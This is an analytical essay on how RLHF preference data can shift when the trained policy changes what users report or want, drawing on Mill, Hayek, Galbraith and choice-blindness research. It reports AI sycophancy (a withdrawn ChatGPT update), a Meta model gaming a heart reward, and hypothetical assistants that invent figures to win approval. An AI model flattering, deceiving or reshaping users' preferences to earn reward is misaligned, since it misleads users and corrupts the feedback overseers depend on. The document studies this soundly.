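# Preference elicitation when elicited preferences depend on the policy being trained

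## Learning from human feedback, and three ways the feedback can depend on the system

Preference elicitation means finding out what people want by asking them or watching what they choose. Economists use it to put a value on clean air, market researchers to design products, and AI developers to train their systems. A developer who cannot write down what makes an answer helpful can still show people two answers, ask which is better, and train the system to give answers more like the ones they pick.

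Learning from human feedback works if people know what they want better than the developer does, and if their preferences stay the same while the system learns. The second condition can fail because the system writes the answers that people compare, those answers inform or mislead the people who read them, and months of use may change what someone looks for in an answer. A *policy* is the rule by which an AI system chooses its outputs, and training changes it. An *elicited preference* is what a person reports or reveals when asked for a comparison, a rating or a choice, which can differ from what the person wants. When elicited preferences depend on the policy, training the policy also changes the preferences it is trained to satisfy.

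### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system, called the policy, by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. The reward is easy to define in chess, but nobody has a formula for it in conversation. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) therefore fits a formula to people's judgments and then trains the policy to score well on it.

The developer starts with a language model that already follows instructions and gives it a prompt, such as a request for comments on a business plan. Language models pick each next word partly at random, so two runs on the same prompt yield two different outputs, A and B. A person reads both and chooses the one they prefer. The developer asks for a choice, rather than a good answer for the model to copy, because judging is much easier than writing. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*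 counts this asymmetry among the core intuitions behind the method. Annotators often mark how strongly they prefer one output, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually keep only the choice itself.

Next the developer turns the choices into scores. A *reward model* is a learned function r(x, y) that takes a prompt x and an output y and predicts how highly people would judge that output. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

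$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}}$$

The left side is the probability that a person prefers A to B. On the right, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% when A and B have equal rewards, 70% when A's reward is 0.85 higher, and 90% when it is 2.2 higher. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to every reward changes no probability.

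To fit the model, the developer adjusts its parameters until the choices people made look as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising, over the whole dataset, the average of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where y_w is the output the person chose and y_l the one the person passed over. A comparison in which the reward model gave the winner a 90% chance adds about 0.1 to the loss, and one in which it gave the winner 10% adds 2.3. Suppose that a share p of people prefer A to B. The expected loss, as a function of the gap d, is −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(d)). Its derivative is σ(d) − p, so the best fit has σ(d) = p, or

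$$d = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fitted gap is therefore the share expressed in different units. The formula does not include who judged, when they judged or what they knew. Lambert's 2026 teaching slides, *Lecture 8*, list what the single number has to combine: helpfulness, honesty, tone, length, taste, the annotator's psychology and culture, and the influence of how the comparison was framed.

The developer then has the policy answer many prompts, scores the answers with the reward model, and changes the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model. Some methods skip the separate reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons in one step. The best known is direct preference optimisation. These methods use the same Bradley-Terry formula, so what follows applies to them too.

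As training changes the policy, its outputs become unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the reward model's scores become unreliable, so the developer collects new comparisons from people. Lambert reports that practitioners want "on-policy" comparisons, meaning comparisons between outputs of the current family of models, and that research supports this preference. A typical small contract with a data vendor delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks, and Meta described fourteen stages of collection for Llama 2, its 2023 language model. The policy trained on one batch of comparisons thus generates the outputs that people compare in the next.

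The mathematics of reinforcement learning came from control engineering, where a given action in a given situation always earns the same reward. It was not designed for rewards that change, and human preferences "constantly drift", as Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*. They add that once developers tune popular models on users' experience, errors in the reward and the strength of the optimiser can combine to produce complicated feedback. One of their examples is a capability that comes and goes as training repeats.

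### How much current training still rests on people

Human feedback is still relevant in 2026, even though much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from rewards that a computer checks automatically, such as whether a proof's final answer is right or a program passes its tests. Those rewards don't depend on users' taste, but they require a right answer. Lambert describes preferences as what developers use when there is none, such as when judging which poem is better, which explanation is clearer, or which tone is kinder.

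A second language model can do the comparing even for those questions. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, another set of slides from the same course, AI feedback was once a disputed idea and is now the default. He estimates that one human comparison costs one to ten dollars or more, and one AI comparison less than a cent. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the more recent studies he cites get the best results by sending the hard cases to people and the rest to a model. His rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, while AI data have low noise and high bias. The exact balance of human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown outside the companies, according to Lambert.

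Company documents confirm that both kinds of data are in use, but not in what proportions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European market covering Claude Opus 5, lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning" among the text and images in the training corpus. Chats may also be used for training if users click a feedback button on them. The summary lists synthetic data too, but doesn't state how much of the preference data came from people.

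OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals for ChatGPT: whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's written rules, and whether users like them. An update in April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI blames several changes acting together, so the episode does not show how much the click-based reward contributed.

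*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the most detailed public account of training a chatbot on feedback from its users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave a "Love" reaction on a message, and they do so on about one message in a thousand. The team took a million labelled examples, raised the share with a Love reaction to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict the chance that a response gets one. This is a yes-or-no prediction about a single response, so it needs no Bradley-Terry comparison. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the live rate of Love reactions.

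They then trained a policy on three rewards: helpfulness with a weight of 0.7, safety with 0.3, and predicted hearts with 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, a weight of 0.1 on hearts raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28%. The tone became more positive and bubbly. Helpfulness scores fell as the weight on hearts rose, and when optimized too strongly for hearts, the model began ending responses with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", which attract hearts without improving the response.

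The rest of the argument depends on where the judgments come from. According to Lambert, professional annotators produce the preference datasets for the most popular models. They work from written instructions, and a developer can decide who they are and what they know. The developer has no such control over users who rate the system, and they may have been talking to it for months. Conversations with a chatbot don't change an AI judge's preferences the way they can change a user's, but AI judges aren't neutral either. Lambert notes that language models favour their own generations, and a judge trained on human comparisons reproduces the preferences those people reported at the time.

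### Options, reports and preferences

A system can change what people report in three ways. Neither this division nor the names used for its parts are standard.

The policy may change which outputs people compare, while their preferences and accuracy stay the same. We call this *changed options*. It happens to some extent in every round of on-policy collection. Lambert stresses that the winning answer in a comparison is only better than the alternative shown; both may be wrong. So when the policy generates new pairs, the winners and margins can shift even with the same judges applying the same standards.

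*Changed reports* occur when the policy alters what people say they prefer by altering what they believe or notice, while what they want stays the same. For example, someone who wants accurate advice may choose an answer containing an invented statistic because the statistic makes it look well researched. That person has misreported their preference without meaning to mislead.

The policy may also change what people want (*changed preferences*). A user who once valued blunt criticism may no longer want it after a year of encouragement from the system. The user reports this new preference accurately, and nobody has deceived them about any fact.

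The literature often treats the last two as one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that existing training methods assume a single fixed reward function, and proposes a formalism in which the reward function changes over time with the person's "cognitive state". This state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. A single variable is enough for the paper's purpose, which is to ask whose evaluation should count, but it is too coarse for a developer who has seen the feedback shift and wants to know how to respond.

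That developer needs to know which route is at work because each calls for a different response. If the options have changed, the comparisons are still good evidence of what people want. The problem is mainly statistical, because old data over-represent outputs that the policy no longer produces, and reweighting can correct this. If the reports have changed, the judges need to be better informed. If the preferences themselves have changed, more information doesn't help, because the judges are already right about what they now want. Someone has to decide whether the earlier or the later preferences should guide training, because that question can't be settled by collecting more data.

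### One shift in the numbers, several possible causes

In the first round of comparisons for the assistant that comments on business plans, people choose between a flattering answer and a plain one, and they split evenly. The fitted reward gap is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so the policy gains nothing by flattering. The developer then trains the model on other aspects of the answers, releases it, and some weeks later asks the model's users to judge another such pair. Now 70% choose the flattering answer. The fitted gap is ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85, so the next round of training will push the policy towards flattery.

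Each of the three routes could have produced that figure, and the reward model gets the same 0.85 in every case. The new policy may write better flattering answers, which still praise the plan but now also point out its weak spot. People's preferences are then unchanged, and the flattering answer satisfies them better. Alternatively, the new flattering answer may back up its praise with a false claim about the size of the market, which the judges cannot check. Or the answers may be no better and no more deceptive than before, but users who have had weeks of praise have come to want it.

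The developer can tell these apart with two further measurements. One is to show the same new pair to people who have never used the system. The other is to give the users the facts they lacked, in this case the true size of the market, and then have them choose again.

If the options changed, both groups should stay at 70%, because the flattering answer really is better by the standards they share. If the false claim caused the increase, outsiders believe it too and give 70%, while informed users return to 50%. If users have come to want praise, outsiders give 50%, because they never developed that preference, and informed users stay at 70%, because they were not missing any facts.

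A mixed case is easy to misread. Suppose the assistant has been telling its users for weeks that a warm reply means it has checked the plan thoroughly and a curt one means it has not. This is false, but the new pair of replies contains no error. Outsiders, who have never heard the claim, split evenly between the two replies, and so do users once someone tells them the truth. What the users want never changed, so this case belongs under changed reports, but their false belief came from using the system and not from the replies on the screen. A developer who tested only outsiders would see 50% and wrongly conclude that the system had changed what its users want.

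| What happened | Users as they are | People who never used the system | Users with the missing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed options | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Changed reports, from a false claim in the answer | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Changed preferences | 70% | 50% | 70% |
| Mixed case: changed reports, from a belief formed through use | 70% | 50% | 50% |

Real shifts will rarely have only one of these causes. To separate the causes, the developer needs one more group, people who have never used the system but know the relevant facts. Suppose 70% of users, 62% of informed users and 55% of informed outsiders choose the flattering answer. On the scale of reward gaps, these shares are 0.85, 0.49 and 0.20. Misinformation accounts for the drop from 0.85 to 0.49, about 0.36. Changed preferences account for the drop from 0.49 to 0.20, or 0.29, because the users and outsiders being compared know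 the same facts. Changed options account for the remaining 0.20, which informed outsiders share. This assumes that the first-round judges already knew the relevant facts, and that tastes in general have not shifted since then for reasons unrelated to the system. Any such shift would be counted as an effect of changed options.

Distinguishing the pure cases doesn't take many judges. With a hundred people in each group, the difference between 50% and 70% is about three standard errors. With twenty-five, it is about one and a half, which chance could easily produce. The finer split, between 62% and 55%, takes about nine hundred people per group to reach three standard errors.

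Finding suitable people is harder than finding enough of them. People who have never used a popular chatbot differ from its users in age, work and attitude to technology, so the two groups might have judged the pair differently even before the system existed. Randomly assigning access would solve this, but a company can do that only with a new version, not with a product that everyone already has. For the informed group, someone must decide which facts were missing. If users learn that praise correlates with bad business decisions, some will switch to the plain answer, but it may be unclear whether they corrected a belief about which answer helps them or changed what they like. The test handles the invented market figure well, but it can't settle every case like this because the line between believing and wanting is not sharp enough.

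Meta's experiment illustrates how much the usual metrics leave open. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of the chatbot, so the groups should have started with the same tastes. The natural first explanation for the 28% rise in hearts is therefore changed options, meaning that the new version wrote more messages of the kind that already attracted hearts. But the rate of hearts is pooled over the test, so it doesn't rule out that some users grew fonder of the bubbly tone as the test went on. Showing the new version's messages to users of the old one would have been a first step towards separating these explanations. Users may also have responded to "Sending Love!" with a heart just to be polite, so those hearts are poor evidence of what they wanted from the answer.

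## The argument that people know their own preferences better than a planner

Developers collect hearts, clicks and comparisons because they accept an old argument: people know what they want better than anyone who decides for them. A *planner* is whoever decides on others' behalf using a model of what they want, whether a government, a designer or a training process. The argument for following people's reports over the planner's own guesses needs four premises:

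1. Access: people know things about their feelings and circumstances that the planner does not.
2. Motive: they have more reason than the planner to get the answer right.
3. Transmission: asking them, or watching what they choose, passes that knowledge on.
4. Independence: what they report does not depend on what the planner does.

If all four premises hold, a policy that gets better reports serves people better. Without independence, that inference fails, because a planner can also get better reports by changing what people say or want. Defenders of the argument tend to focus on the other three premises and leave independence unstated.

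### Mill on knowing and caring

The classic source for access and motive is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argues that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, never for the adult's own good. He writes that the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowledge about their own feelings and circumstances "immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. Except in cases of close attachment, other people's interest in someone's well-being is also "trifling" compared with his own. Outsiders who overrule him have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false or, if true, may not fit his case. Mill accepts that people make mistakes about their own good and wants others to advise them, even unasked, but he denies that others would do better by deciding for them.

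Mill also has a different argument, that a person's way of arranging his life is best simply because it is "his own mode". Turner (2020), in *The Arguments of On Liberty*, distinguishes the two arguments. On his reading, Mill values individuality because it improves people and societies over time, but bases the absolute ban on paternalism on competence, the principle that whoever is likely to make a decision best should make it. Turner finds the same reasoning in Mill's view that local authorities should handle purely local business because central government lacks detailed knowledge of local people and things. Competence is an empirical matter, so evidence could defeat the argument based on it. Turner thinks Mill could give up the absolute ban in light of modern psychology and still keep his case for free discussion and varied ways of life.

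Mill's premises fit some training data much better than others. He had in mind an adult deciding about his own life. A professional annotator may be comparing two answers to somebody else's question about running a business. She has no special knowledge of that person's circumstances and little stake in the result. A user who rates a reply to her own question knows her circumstances and has a stake in the advice, although her single rating will hardly change the next model. She may also have been talking to the system for months. So the system has had the most opportunity to change the preferences of the people Mill's argument fits best.

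### Hayek on passing the knowledge on

A planner can't use people's knowledge without first obtaining it. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) asked how an economy can use facts that no single person possesses. He meant what he called knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are sailing half empty, an estate agent knows which houses are available this week, and a manager knows which machine is idle. Scientific experts don't have this knowledge, and Hayek argued that statistics can't convey it to a central board, because statisticians must group together items that differ in location, quality and other ways that may matter for the decision.

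His solution was to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who can learn from prices what he needs to know about everyone else. If tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and people who use it economise. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise in turn, and the adjustment spreads through the economy although hardly anyone knows what started it. The cause might have been a new use for tin or the loss of a mine, and Hayek thought it very significant that users don't need to know which.

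RLHF only partly fits Hayek's argument. An annotator's comparison conveys something the developer couldn't have written down, but the developer then pools the comparisons into a single reward model and trains one policy on it, which looks more like Hayek's central board than his market. Pooling discards the annotator's circumstances, much as statistics discard the location and quality of goods. A user who tells the assistant to be blunt, and gets blunt answers from then on, is closer to Hayek's "man on the spot." His essay therefore gives stronger support to letting people steer their own assistants than to averaging their preferences.

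### The premise that usually goes unstated

Mill never states the independence premise, and his case against compulsion doesn't need it. He knew that society forms people's desires. He thought a person had a character only if his desires were "his own", meaning that they expressed his nature as his own culture had developed it. He complained that his contemporaries had followed custom for so long that it no longer occurred to them to want anything else. He wrote that society has "absolute power" over people throughout childhood, and concluded that since it has had all those years to make them capable of rational conduct, it has no excuse for ordering them about once they are grown.

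An adult can thus keep authority over her own life after discovering that other people shaped her tastes. But her satisfaction is weaker evidence than it looks that they shaped her well. When adults say they had a good upbringing, for example, they are judging it by a standard the upbringing gave them. A training process makes a similar inference when it takes approval as a sign that the last change to the policy was an improvement, and this inference requires the preferences behind the approval to be independent of the policy.

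Hayek's 1945 essay doesn't discuss the premise either. He objects to economists who treat preferences and resources as "given" to one mind, but he doesn't ask whether the preferences would stay the same under a different plan. Most of his examples are facts that don't depend on who asks about them, such as a steamer being half empty. His tin example also shows what goes wrong when the premise fails. Users of tin can ignore why its price rose because they should respond the same way whatever the cause. But a developer who sees approval of flattery rise needs to know whether the options, the reports or the preferences changed, because each calls for a different response. The developer is in a similar position to a trader who has cornered the market in tin and learns little about scarcity from a price he set himself.

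In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) argued that production can't be justified by the wants it satisfies if it also creates those wants. He imagined a man whom demons gave a craving each morning, sometimes for silk shirts and sometimes for orange squash. It would be reasonable to find him the goods. But if the man had cultivated the demons himself, and feeding them made them more demanding, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith thought that production in rich societies similarly created the wants it satisfied, through emulation and advertising. He compared economists who still treated wants as independent of production to a humanitarian who keeps raising money for hospital beds while the town doctor knocks down pedestrians to keep the beds full.

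Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He conceded that nearly all wants beyond food, shelter and sex come from living among other people. Nobody wanted novels before novels existed, and readers don't develop a taste for Jane Austen on their own. But he argued that if this made a want unimportant, all art and literature would be unimportant, and schools would be wrong to teach poetry.

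Hayek is right that a contrived need can be as urgent as any other, and Galbraith's own example of the doctor supports him. A pedestrian with a broken leg urgently needs a hospital bed, no matter who broke the leg. But the example also shows that the number of patients the doctor treats shouldn't be used to measure his service to the town, because he can increase that number by hitting pedestrians with his car.

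In the rest of his reply, Hayek did rely on a version of the independence premise. He wrote that all producers try to influence consumers, but no single producer can determine what consumers want. A producer's success depends on what rivals do and on many other influences, and each consumer chooses among all the offers. Even if each consumer were under pressure from only one producer, he thought the example of other consumers would soon outweigh that pressure. He wrote that Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants.

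Hayek's argument allows for preferences that have been influenced, as long as the planner whose work people are judging is only one modest influence among many. Whether this holds for a chatbot is an empirical question. Users can switch to a rival assistant, and they still have friends, books and colleagues. But a chatbot talks to each user separately, so users may see little of how others are using it. And if rival companies all train on user approval, their systems may push users' preferences in the same direction instead of offsetting one another. Hayek's argument also concerned deliberate control, whereas a training process can reward a change in people's tastes without anyone at the company having intended it.

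### What psychologists have found about self-knowledge

Access and motive are claims about human psychology, so experiments can bear on them. The best-known challenge to access is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviewed evidence suggesting that people may have little or no direct access to their higher-order mental processes. People sometimes fail to notice something that had an important influence on their response, or notice it without realizing that it had an effect.

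In one study, researchers posing as market surveyors asked shoppers to judge four identical pairs of nylon stockings. According to *What We Don't Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, a summary of this research, shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by about four to one. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons.

The shoppers were wrong about why they chose, but it is harder to say that they were wrong about what they wanted, since the stockings were identical. Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, argues that sceptical readings of the study pick the wrong target for introspection. In any case, Mill's premise concerns feelings and circumstances, and someone can know that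 she is bored without knowing what bored her. A developer can deal with the position effect by randomising which side each answer appears on.

Experiments on *choice blindness* are more troubling, because people in them seem to lose track of the choice itself. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first, which Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005. Participants saw pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked them to explain their choice, but on three of the fifteen trials used a card trick to hand over the other face. Participants missed 87% of the switches at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some gave reasons that were true only of the face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase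 Choice Blindness* reports that researchers found no significant difference between the reasons given for switched and unswitched faces on markers such as certainty, specificity and emotionality. A developer who asks annotators to justify their choices will probably get fluent explanations, but these don't prove that the choices were sound.

People who miss a switch may still have had a preference, though. Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2014), in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, had 88 people rate how sympathetic they found twenty faces on a ten-point scale. On three trials the researchers showed them a rating three points away from the one they had given and asked them to explain it. Participants missed nearly 41% of these changes. But when the researchers revealed that they had altered some ratings and asked for the originals, participants gave the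 altered rating in only 3% of cases. *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which combines behavioural tests with pupil measurements, adds that people may detect a switch without reporting it, and concludes that many participants aren't choice blind at all. The 87% figure is therefore better read as the share of switches that people didn't report than as the share of choices with no preference behind them. Still, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that seconds after a switch, people often like the swapped-in option more, which suggests that answering a question can itself help to form a preference.

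People also make systematic errors when they predict their own feelings. In 1998, Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen reported on about 200 office workers who chose a snack for delivery the following week. Among those due to receive it right after lunch, when they would not be hungry, 42% of the workers who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 26% of those who had just eaten. The hungry workers chose as if they would still be hungry when the snack arrived. In the same year, Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported that assistant professors expected a tenure decision to affect their happiness for years, but former candidates who had been turned down were about as happy as those who had succeeded. This evidence is less direct because the forecasters and the former candidates were different people.

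These forecasting errors damage Mill's case more than the stocking experiment does, because many decisions about one's own good depend on predicting future feelings. They also limit what a developer can learn from a rating. A user can say which reply pleases her now, but she may be a poor judge of how she will feel after a year of such replies. Still, Mill's claim was comparative. Refuting it requires showing that someone else would judge better, and most of these experiments show only that people are fallible.

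### Correcting people's choices

Some economists think that a planner can do better, at least sometimes. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler argued this in their 2003 article *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*. In their example, a cafeteria director finds that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. Since she has to put something first, Sunstein and Thaler suggest that she choose the order that leaves customers best off, while still letting them take whatever they like. They also cite a study by Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea of a company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Participation rose from 49% to 86%, although employees were free to join or leave under either rule.

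Such a result is evidence against independence as well as competence. An employer who read enrolment as a report of what employees wanted would conclude under the old rule that about half wanted to save, and under the new rule that nearly everyone did. Roughly 37% of employees seem to have gone along with whatever the employer chose, so the employer can't use their behaviour to judge which rule is better.

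Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to say more exactly when a planner may set a choice aside. They give the example of an American visitor to London who looks left, sees no traffic, and steps in front of a car coming from the right. Nobody would infer that the visitor wanted to be hit. In their 2009 article *Beyond Revealed Preference*, a choice situation has two parts. One is the menu X, the set of available options. The other is an *ancillary condition* d, such as the order of the menu or the time of day, which may influence the choice but shouldn't matter to the planner's evaluation. Let C(X, d) be the options that the person would choose from X under d. Then x is unambiguously better than y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available:

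$$x\,P^{*}\,y \iff y \notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d)\ \text{with } x,y\in X$$

If she takes the cake when it comes first and the fruit when that comes first, neither is unambiguously better. The planner can sometimes determine which is better by discarding choices made under a misunderstanding, such as the visitor's step into the road.

The flattering assistant is a hard case for this framework. Suppose that a user picks the plain answer before months of use and the flattering answer afterwards. If exposure to the assistant counts as an ancillary condition, neither answer is unambiguously better, so the planner cannot rank them. The planner can discard the later choice as a misunderstanding if an invented market figure caused the switch, but not if the user's tastes changed. It is also disputable whether exposure should count as an ancillary condition, since a change of taste might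 be something that ought to matter.

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman used Hayek's argument against paternalists in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009). To correct a choice, the planner must know what the person really prefers, how strong her bias is, what she already does to control it, how it interacts with her other biases, and how much people differ. Suppose impatience leads someone to eat three more desserts a month than she would on reflection, but an exaggerated fear of illness leads her to eat three fewer, so she already eats the right number. If a planner who knows only about the impatience removes it with a tax, she will eat three too few. Rizzo and Whitman also question the usual assumption that the patient, far-sighted preference is the true one. When someone wants dessert tonight and wishes tomorrow that she had refused it, the planner needs a reason for favoring the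 later preference.

Their reply is strong against a planner who has to find out what people want. Even the employer with the savings plan doesn't know which of the 37% are better off enrolled. The reply is weaker against a planner who can shape preferences, because it is easier to be right about preferences you can change.

### A planner who predicts preferences because he produced them

Suppose a planner can give people any musical tastes he chooses. He decides that Ana will love marching bands, and he controls what music she hears and who she hears it with until she does. He then correctly predicts every record she chooses. Ana's friends predict her choices less accurately, and so does Ana when he asks her on Monday what she will play on Friday. He seems to know her preferences better than she does.

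In some respects he does. He forecasts her choices better, and he knows why she likes marches. She may not know why, and the stocking study suggests that she might confidently give another explanation. But Ana knows that she wants to hear a march now, even if she didn't predict it and doesn't know where the taste came from. The access premise still holds because she is not mistaken about her feelings. Motive holds because it is her evening, and transmission holds because she will answer accurately if he asks, so independence is the only premise that has failed.

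His perfect record also tells him nothing about whether marches were a good choice. Had he made her love opera instead, he would have predicted her opera records just as well, and she would have been just as pleased with them. Bayes' rule makes the point in numbers. Say that a policy *fits* if it gives people what they would have wanted without its influence, and that the planner starts out thinking this 50% likely. Suppose first that he has no influence on tastes, and that people approve of a policy 90% of the time if it fits and 30% of the time if it doesn't. When they approve, the probability that it fits rises to

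$$\frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.3\times 0.5}=75\%$$

If the policy influences people so that they approve of it 80% of the time even when it fits them poorly, their approval raises the probability that it fits well only to about 53%. If they approve of every policy, the probability stays at 50%. Their approval is sincere in all three cases.

The result changes if the planner deceives Ana. Suppose she still prefers opera, but he falsely tells her that the opera house has closed, so she chooses the marching band. He now knows better than Ana what she would choose if she knew the facts. Mill's premise covers circumstances as well as feelings, and the planner has taken away her advantage on circumstances. Telling her the truth would restore it. In the earlier case, telling Ana that he gave her the taste for marches on purpose might make her angry, but she might still love them.

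This leaves open whether the planner should now play Ana marches or try to reverse his effect on her taste. Philosophers call preferences that people form by adjusting to what is available *adaptive preferences*, and disagree about how much weight these preferences deserve. Either way, the planner can't cite Ana's enjoyment as evidence that he chose well.

### Three reasons for listening to annotators

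The damage that dependence does to a training process varies with the developer's reason for consulting people. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They can supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can hold authority, so that their verdict, like a vote, gives the developer a reason to act because of who they are. Coyne argues that developers rarely make clear which role they have in mind, and that the choice affects whom they should recruit, what they should ask, and how they should check and combine the answers.

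OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model trained to follow instructions, is Coyne's main example of extension. Its developers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and in recruiting annotators they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off. When annotators extend the designers' judgment, the independence premise matters little, because the annotators' own preferences were never the target. If months of contact with the model give them a taste for flattery, they have become worse at their job. The designers can detect this by retesting them on examples the designers have already labelled, and can overrule them in the meantime. A single test at recruitment would miss the change. Repeated tests will also miss it if the designers use the model every day, come to like its tone, and revise their labels to match, because the two groups will still agree.

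Evidence about facts is more fragile. Coyne notes that developers can use Condorcet's jury theorem to defend majority voting on factual questions. If 101 judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Suppose the policy learns to write false answers that look well researched, and each judge's accuracy on those answers falls to 40%. The majority is then right about 2% of the time, and adding judges makes it less accurate. The judges still agree with one another as often as before, because a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split contain the same amount of disagreement. A developer who checks quality by measuring agreement between annotators would therefore see no change.

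Coyne's other kind of evidence concerns what a community believes or prefers, for instance whether it finds a word offensive. A change in people's preferences doesn't make this evidence false. If users have come to like praise, a representative sample will show that correctly. But the developer has to specify which community it means, and at what time. A poll of current users after they have used the product for a year is good evidence of what they like now, but not of what they would have liked without it.

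The authority role depends most on independence, and Coyne comes close to saying so. He compares annotators in this role to a "mini-legislature", whose standing comes from being a random or representative sample of the public and from the developer's consent to be bound by it. He rejects any mixture of authority and extension as inconsistent. Designers would suppress the independence that authority requires if they selected annotators who agree with them, calibrated annotators with worked examples, or overrode them when they deviate. A policy that changes what annotators want would threaten the same independence, even if nobody intended it to.

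Being persuaded by an assistant can't by itself disqualify people from judging it, or voters who had listened to their government couldn't re-elect it. The problem is that the assistant being judged is the one persuading them, and it does so in private. A court would dismiss a juror whom the defendant had coached for months, even if the juror's verdict was sincere. Random selection doesn't solve this. If 90% of the public uses the assistant, about 90% of a representative panel will be users. A panel of people who have never used it would escape most of the influence, but it wouldn't represent the public.

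Coyne leaves open whether sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree, comes partly from giving annotators the wrong role. But he warns of "responsibility laundering", in which a developer advertises its annotators as independent experts or representatives of the public while keeping much of the control, so that responsibility for harmful outputs seems to pass to them. A company would be doing much the same thing if its assistant taught users to enjoy praise and the company then defended the praise by pointing to those users' votes.

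## Preferences that form while people are being asked

Everyone in the cases so far had a preference to report, even Ana, whose planner gave her one. But many psychologists think people often have no stored ranking when they face an unfamiliar or difficult question. On this view, people work out a preference on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, which partly depends on the wording of the question and the form of the answer. If they are right, asking people what they prefer helps create the preference the developer is trying to measure.

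### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

In the classic demonstration, *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) offered people pairs of bets with nearly the same expected value, the average payoff over many plays. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of $3.95. The risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an expected value of $3.94.

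In the first experiment, 173 male students said whether they would rather play the safe bet or the risky bet in each pair. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. The students chose the safe bet about half the time, but 127 of them (73%) then asked more for the risky bet in every pair where they had chosen the safe one. Choosing the risky bet and then asking more for the safe one was rare, and 144 students never did it. The students were not indifferent between the bets. They rated the strength of their preferences at about three on average on a four-point scale, and no lower when they later contradicted themselves.

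Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually by too little. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. A second experiment with 49 pairs supported this explanation. The size of the possible loss strongly affected which bet people chose but not their prices, while the size of the possible win affected only their prices. One student said that choosing and pricing had given him "two different perspectives on the problem".

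Slovic later generalised the result. In a 1995 article, he argued that people build preferences when they need them, using the considerations that seem relevant at the time, rather than already having complete rankings to reveal (recounted in Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Position*).

Making a choice can also change people's preferences. In an experiment that the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1956, participants rated household products, chose one of two to keep, and then rated the products again. They rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. An annotator who compares answers all day may therefore finish with firmer preferences than she started with.

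### Stable preferences measured with noise

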